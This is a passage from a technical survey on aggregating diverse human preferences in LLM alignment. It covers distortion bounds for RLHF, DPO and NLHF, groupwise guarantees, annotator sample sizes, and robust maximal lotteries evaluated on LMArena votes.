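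Some of the loss of variety is welcome. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers to a set of programming problems, 38% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the drop came from eliminating mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In story writing, RL-Zero preserved nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's, while Think and Instruct beat the base model more than 97% of the time.

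Responses can also vary in wording without varying in content. Think's stories used a much wider range of phrases than the base model's but were more alike in meaning. On questions about values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or just inconsistency.

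Training does not have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the target data, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that samples k responses to a prompt and is meant to make them both good and different. But a general reward for difference could favor responses that nobody wants. The game with k + 1 players rewards a different response only if some people prefer it to every other response offered.

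Developers often raise the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, to get more varied responses. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on 21 models and found that higher settings did not consistently cover more of people's values. Asking one model for four diverse responses at once did cover more. Four alignment methods also learned both traditional and secular preferences better from these responses than from responses sampled separately from all 21 models.

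A model can also write four answers in a single reply, which challenges the case for independent sampling. This requires no new architecture, and the model can avoid repeating itself. However, it is slower, and prompting alone does not provide the k/(k+1) guarantee. A developer who wants to test the theory should still include this method as a baseline and measure how often people prefer a rival response to everything in each set.

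## What a win rate leaves out: strength of preference and changes of population

A win rate measures the share of people who prefer one response to another, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. If 51% of people slightly prefer A to B and the other 49% strongly prefer B, A's win rate is still 51%. We can represent the strength of these preferences by giving each person a utility for each response, which is a number that measures how satisfied they would be with it. The table shows two sets of utilities that produce the same rankings.

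| | Utilities of the 51% (A, B) | Utilities of the 49% (A, B) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0, 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A maximal lottery depends only on the rankings, so it always picks A. In case 1, A's average utility is about a third of B's. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average utility of 0.5 in both cases, which is at least two thirds of the best average. The coin toss lowers the win rate against A by only half a percentage point.

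### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio, over all profiles and all utilities that fit them, of the highest average utility any response could achieve to the average utility of the rule's output. For the 51–49 profile alone, the worst ratio is about 2.9 if the model always gives A and 1.5 if it gives A or B with equal probability.

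The measure needs a limit on how strongly one person can feel. Ebadian and colleagues point out that without one, a few people might care enormously while everyone else is indifferent. No rule could then guarantee a distortion much below m, the number of responses, and picking a response uniformly at random already achieves m. The usual remedy is to assume that each person's utilities add up to one, as in the table above. This is a substantial assumption because it means everyone has the same total satisfaction to distribute.

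Under this assumption, the distortion for the necklace prompt depends mainly on whether the model randomizes.

| What the model gives | Worst ratio for the necklace profile |
|---|---|
| Always B (the Borda winner) | 5.5 |
| Always A | 4.2 |
| Maximal lottery (50% A, 20% B, 30% C) | 2.2 |
| Each response a third of the time | 1.9 |
| Random dictatorship (40% A, 35% B, 25% C) | 1.9 |

The maximal lottery is the worst of the three here. It selects B only 20% of the time, which is bad if the 35% who rank B first care about little else.

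#### Rules that pick one response

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the bounds for profiles of any kind. Plurality has a distortion of at most m². Its winner is the favorite of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m, since a person's favorite can't be below their average utility. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no response can average more than 1. No other rule that picks one response does better by more than a constant factor.

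If each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features, plurality's distortion over m responses is at most about m × d, according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025). This bound is tighter than the one without that assumption only when there are fewer features than responses.

Neither Borda nor any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner has a finite bound. In the earlier example where 100 people have different favorites and all rank y second, y beats every other response by 99 to 1, so all of these rules pick it. The rankings are the same whether people care only about their favorites or like y almost as much. In the first case, y satisfies nobody. In the second, y is by far the best choice, and random dictatorship achieves about a hundredth of y's average utility.

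#### What lotteries gain

Boutilier and colleagues proved that a lottery's distortion must grow at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of responses. Ebadian and colleagues found the first rule that achieves this rate. With probability 1/2, their rule picks one of the m responses uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a set of k = √m responses from the kind of lottery used for the k-response guarantee, then picks a member of that set uniformly at random.

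1. The uniform pick has an average utility of 1/m, because each person's utilities add up to one.
2. On average, fewer than 1/k of people prefer the best response to every member of the set. Everyone else likes some member at least as much, and gets that member with probability 1/k. The average utility of this pick is therefore at least (u* − 1/k)/k, which equals u*/√m − 1/m.
3. Averaging the two halves cancels 1/m and leaves u*/(2√m), so the distortion is at most 2√m.

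With 100 responses, this bound of 2√m is 20, while any rule that picks a single response can lose a factor of about 2,400. Neither result is much use for free text, because the square root of the number of possible texts is still enormous, and nobody would release a model that picks a text uniformly at random half of the time. With four responses, the bound is 4, which is no better than choosing uniformly at random.

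Much smaller bounds hold if people and responses are points in a space and people prefer closer responses. Anshelevich and colleagues report that one deterministic rule then has a distortion of 3, measured in average distance, however many responses are ranked. This assumption strongly restricts people's tastes. If one person loves two responses, anyone else who loves one of them must also like the other. That is doubtful for text, because one person may enjoy both puns and poems while another enjoys only puns.

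Ebadian and colleagues also study proportional fairness, a measure that divides each person's utility for an alternative by their utility for the lottery, then averages these ratios over the population. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves the average unchanged, so the measure doesn't require comparing people's scales. For every profile, some lottery keeps this average below a bound that grows like log m, for every alternative and whatever the utilities are. In the 51–49 case, the best lottery by this measure gives A about 50.5% of the time. Always giving A leaves the average unbounded, because the 49% might get zero utility from A.

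### Choices that reveal strength

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gets much better bounds by assuming that people's choices are noisy. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and these utilities no longer have to add up to one. The person chooses y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person instead of the whole population.

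Here β measures how sharply choices follow utility. It is not the KL penalty weight that earlier sections called β. When β is 4.6, a person who values y at 1 and z at 0 chooses y 99% of the time. If they value y only 0.1 more than z, they choose y 61% of the time.

This kind of noise carries information about how strongly people prefer a response. In case 1 above, the 51% who prefer A would choose it only slightly more often than B, while the other 49% would almost always choose B. With β = 4.6, B wins 73% of all comparisons. A maximal lottery computed from these comparisons therefore selects B, the better response on average.

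The distortion of NLHF is at most

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For β = 4.6 it is about 2.3, so the trained model achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

The proof converts a win rate into a statement about satisfaction. The probability of choosing y rises most steeply when the two utilities are equal, at a rate of β/4 per unit of utility. Over the full range from 0 to 1 it rises by only c = σ(β) − ½, because the curve flattens. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to show that, for a random person,

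P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × (average utility of y) − c × (average utility of z).

The same inequality holds for lotteries. Let z be the response with the highest average utility, and let y be drawn from the maximal lottery. The lottery's win rate against z is at least one half, so the left side is at least zero. The average utility of z is therefore at most β/(4c) times the lottery's, which matches the bound above.

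No method can guarantee a smaller factor if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while everyone else mildly likes all the others equally. The group sizes can be set so that each response wins half its comparisons against every other. The data then don't show which response is special, even though its average utility is higher than the others' by the full factor.

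When each person makes several comparisons, a rule might find the special response by using information about which judgments came from the same person. The lower bound then applies only to rules that give little probability to a response that loses every majority vote. Complete rankings record which judgments came from the same person, so a rule that uses more than pairwise shares might do better than β/2.

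#### The ordinary methods

Without a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO put all the probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) reduced the upper bound to exactly twice that of NLHF, assuming that each person's ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model.

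| Rule | Distortion with noisy choices | Bound when β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | About β/2 | 2.3 |
| Borda | About β | 4.7 |
| Copeland | About β | 4.7 |
| Plurality | At least about half of m or of e^β, whichever is smaller | Grows with m up to a limit |
| Random dictatorship | At least about m | No bound independent of m |

This reverses the classical result, which favored plurality and counted strongly against Borda. Alipour and Goyal count the reversal in favor of the noisy model, because few voting theorists would recommend plurality. They also show that a rule picking one response from majority margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8. Randomizing therefore still helps, but much less than in the classical setting.

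The value of this guarantee depends on why people's choices are noisy. If people waver because they barely care, wavering is a good measure of how strong their preferences are. But a careless annotator who feels strongly looks the same as an indifferent one. The model also gives everyone the same β, so a decisive person would appear to have strong preferences even if they didn't. And the bound grows without limit as choices become consistent, so a developer who persuades people to rank carefully removes the signal that the guarantee depends on.

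### Staying near the starting model

A KL limit widens the gap between the methods. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same KL distance of the starting model. NLHF keeps its bound on distortion because the opposing policies in its training game are held to the same limit and include the best permitted policy. RLHF's distortion, however, can grow exponentially with β.

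Their construction uses three responses, D, E and F. Let β = 4.6, and suppose 95% of people value D at 0.22, E at 0 and F at 1, while the other 5% value only E, at 1. D has an average utility of 0.21 and E of 0.05, and people choose D over E about 70% of the time. Suppose also that F appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as D or E, so the scores of D and E depend almost entirely on how often they beat F. Both usually lose, but E wins 5.9% of the time and D only 5.1%, because the small group almost always picks E.

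RLHF therefore gives E a higher score than D. This ordering would do no harm if the model could give F, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never gives F, and the KL limit prevents training from making it common. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to E, whose average utility is a quarter of D's. NLHF compares D with E directly and favors D.

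RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the two responses in each pair are chosen in a correlated way instead of independently. Gölz and colleagues note that this also matters for public leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, because they often show new and highly ranked models more frequently.

#### The 2026 reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which shares one author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. They analyze RLHF with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under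 the starting model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users disagree. That conclusion is fair if developers collect comparisons of the model's own recent outputs, but it is less reassuring for a dataset like CoVal, whose responses came from a process designed to divide opinion. In one CoVal example from an earlier section, the starting model gave a response a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ among four options. If the data contain all four equally often, B is about 31, and a bound of order 31β guarantees very little.

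The two papers do not contradict each other, because the exponential example of Gölz and colleagues relies on such a mismatch. They left open how well RLHF performs without one. The reply answers that question only up to a constant, whereas NLHF's factor of one half is exact and holds even with a mismatch.

### Guarantees for separate groups

A model can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the NLHF bound to many groups at once. They assume that the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings, and that the model may answer different groups differently. For every group on a list fixed in advance, the group's average utility is then within the same factor, about β/2, of what the best single lottery for that group would achieve.

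This is simple if the groups don't overlap, because the developer can solve a separate game for each. But one person may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and can still receive only one lottery. The GLHF algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. It blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, asks that user for one comparison, and updates each of those groups. A group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data. Adding groups increases the amount of data needed only logarithmically.

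If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Distortion is therefore much lower than the worst-case guarantee when group membership predicts people's preferences well.

Brodkey and colleagues ran two experiments. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The other used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave while playing 16 personas. In both, the ratings served as utilities, and the learner saw only one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the ratio for the worst-served group. A ratio of 1 matches the best single lottery for that group.

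| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF left the worst-off group worse off than no training did. It raised the population's average by moving probability toward coffees that some groups disliked. In these runs every comparison followed the ratings exactly, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With β = 4, the worst-group ratios were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

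The experiments support the method, but they don't show how much it would help with people's views on actual model responses. The coffee data come from real people but are about four drinks, and no people were involved in the experiment with text answers about the sky. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data.

### Seventeen people per prompt

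These guarantees concern the population whose preferences went into the calculation. Halpern and colleagues point out that feedback has to generalize to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. The last of these is a problem even for a single prompt with a complete list of responses.

CoVal has about 17 people per prompt. If a population is evenly split on a pair, the share of a random sample of 17 that prefers one response has a standard error of √(0.25/17), or about 12 percentage points. If 60% of the population prefers one response, a majority of the sample will prefer the other about 20% of the time. This chance falls to 10% if the true share is 65%, and to 1% if it is 75%.

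These errors can also change the kind of result a rule produces. In 31% of random samples of 17 people from the necklace population, one of the three groups has an outright majority. Those samples contain no cycle, so the maximal lottery always picks that group's favorite instead of mixing all three groups' favorites.

Adding people reduces the standard error slowly. Getting it down to three percentage points takes about 280 people per prompt, and having a 95% chance of identifying the winning side of a 51–49 split takes about 6,800. A developer who can't recruit that many should treat close majorities as undecided, which is another reason not to give all the probability to a response that wins narrowly.

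These figures assume a random sample. CoVal's participants volunteered and are younger than the general population, and recruiting more people like them would not remove the resulting bias.

### Learning from scattered judgments

People's views on one prompt may help predict their views on another, so a developer doesn't have to treat each prompt in isolation. Qiu studies how much this can help. In Qiu's setup, each data point is one randomly drawn person's view on one randomly drawn issue. The model must then take a position on every issue, but it can take only some combinations of positions.

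For yes-or-no issues, the quality of a combination is the average share of people who agree with it. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement in the sample is within ε of the agreement in the population for every possible combination at once, if the number of data points is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is an unspecified constant, and V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of issues on which it could produce every pattern of yes and no. The combination that agrees best with the sample falls short of the best possible one by at most 2ε.

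The bound depends on the total number of judgments but not on the number of people who judge each prompt. A rigid model could therefore learn well from one judgment on each of many prompts. A flexible model needs far more data because it can fit random noise in the sample. Large language models are extremely flexible, so we probably can't conclude much about them directly from the bound.

For issues with N possible outcomes, Qiu gives a similar bound for rules that score collective rankings. The required number of individual rankings is roughly (c/ε²) × N log N times the number of issues. With CoVal's 1,078 prompts, four responses each and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600,000 rankings if c is 1, compared with CoVal's 18,384 assessments. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer rankings may well be enough in practice.

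Both results concern an average over issues. A model can match people's preferences on most issues and still get them wrong on one that matters greatly to a few people.

### When the mix of groups changes

Even with perfect data, the users of a released model may differ from the people who ranked its responses. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three language models and two groups of users, one writing in English and the other in Spanish. Each comparison below has a margin of 0.6, meaning 80% prefer the winner.

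- Among English users, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3.
- Among Spanish users, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1.

The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. If 49% of users write in English, the combined preferences form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives 49.5% each to models 1 and 3 and 1% to model 2. If 51% write in English, model 1 beats both others and gets 100%. This shift of two percentage points roughly doubles model 1's probability and eliminates model 3. Spanish users would then always get model 1, even though it wins only 20% of their comparisons with model 3.

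The lottery changes suddenly even though the win rates barely change. If the developer keeps the old lottery after the shift, its win rate against model 1 is still 49.4%. The sudden change comes from requiring a win rate of at least 50%, so a developer who accepts slightly less can avoid it.

#### Optimizing for the worst mix

A robust lottery maximizes the win rate against the strongest rival under the least favorable plausible mix of groups. The developer sets a radius ρ, the largest share of the population that might move between groups. With ρ = 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, every mix is possible, so the lottery maximizes the win rate against the strongest rival in the worst single group. The developer can compute the lottery with a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of models times the number of groups.

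In the example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time, model 2 one third of the time, and model 3 never. It includes model 2 because model 2 beats model 3 among Spanish users.

| Lowest win rate against any model | English users | Spanish users |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

However, the robust lottery loses to model 1 by 60% to 40% in both groups, and so under every mix of them. It gives up the guarantee of a win rate of at least one half in the actual population to protect whichever group would otherwise do worst. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the mix is to change and how much weight the developer puts on the worst-off group.

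*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* tests the method on votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. The researchers grouped votes by the language of the prompt. On the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two groups drawn in proportion to their size preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with a radius of 1 spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

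A larger radius raised the win rate on held-out votes in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the data used to fit the lottery and on new votes fell from about six percentage points to two. The same trade-off appeared in HUMAINE, a dataset that groups annotators by ethnicity.

These experiments rank whole models over many prompts, and a leaderboard can collect thousands of votes per group. But if 17 people rank the responses to a single prompt and they split evenly into four groups, each group has about four members, and the standard error of a pairwise share within a group is about 25 percentage points.

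*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives a formula for choosing the radius when a sample determines the group sizes. For four groups and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.05 with a sample of 10,000 people and reaches its maximum of 1 with a sample of 17. A radius of 1 allows every possible mix of the groups. The formula also assumes that the preferences within each group are known, which would not be true in the sample of 17, where groups would average about four people.

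A robust lottery's protection covers only mixtures of the groups that the developer has labeled. LMArena's public data identify users only by the language of their prompts, so a lottery computed from them cannot protect a religious minority or an age group spread across all languages.
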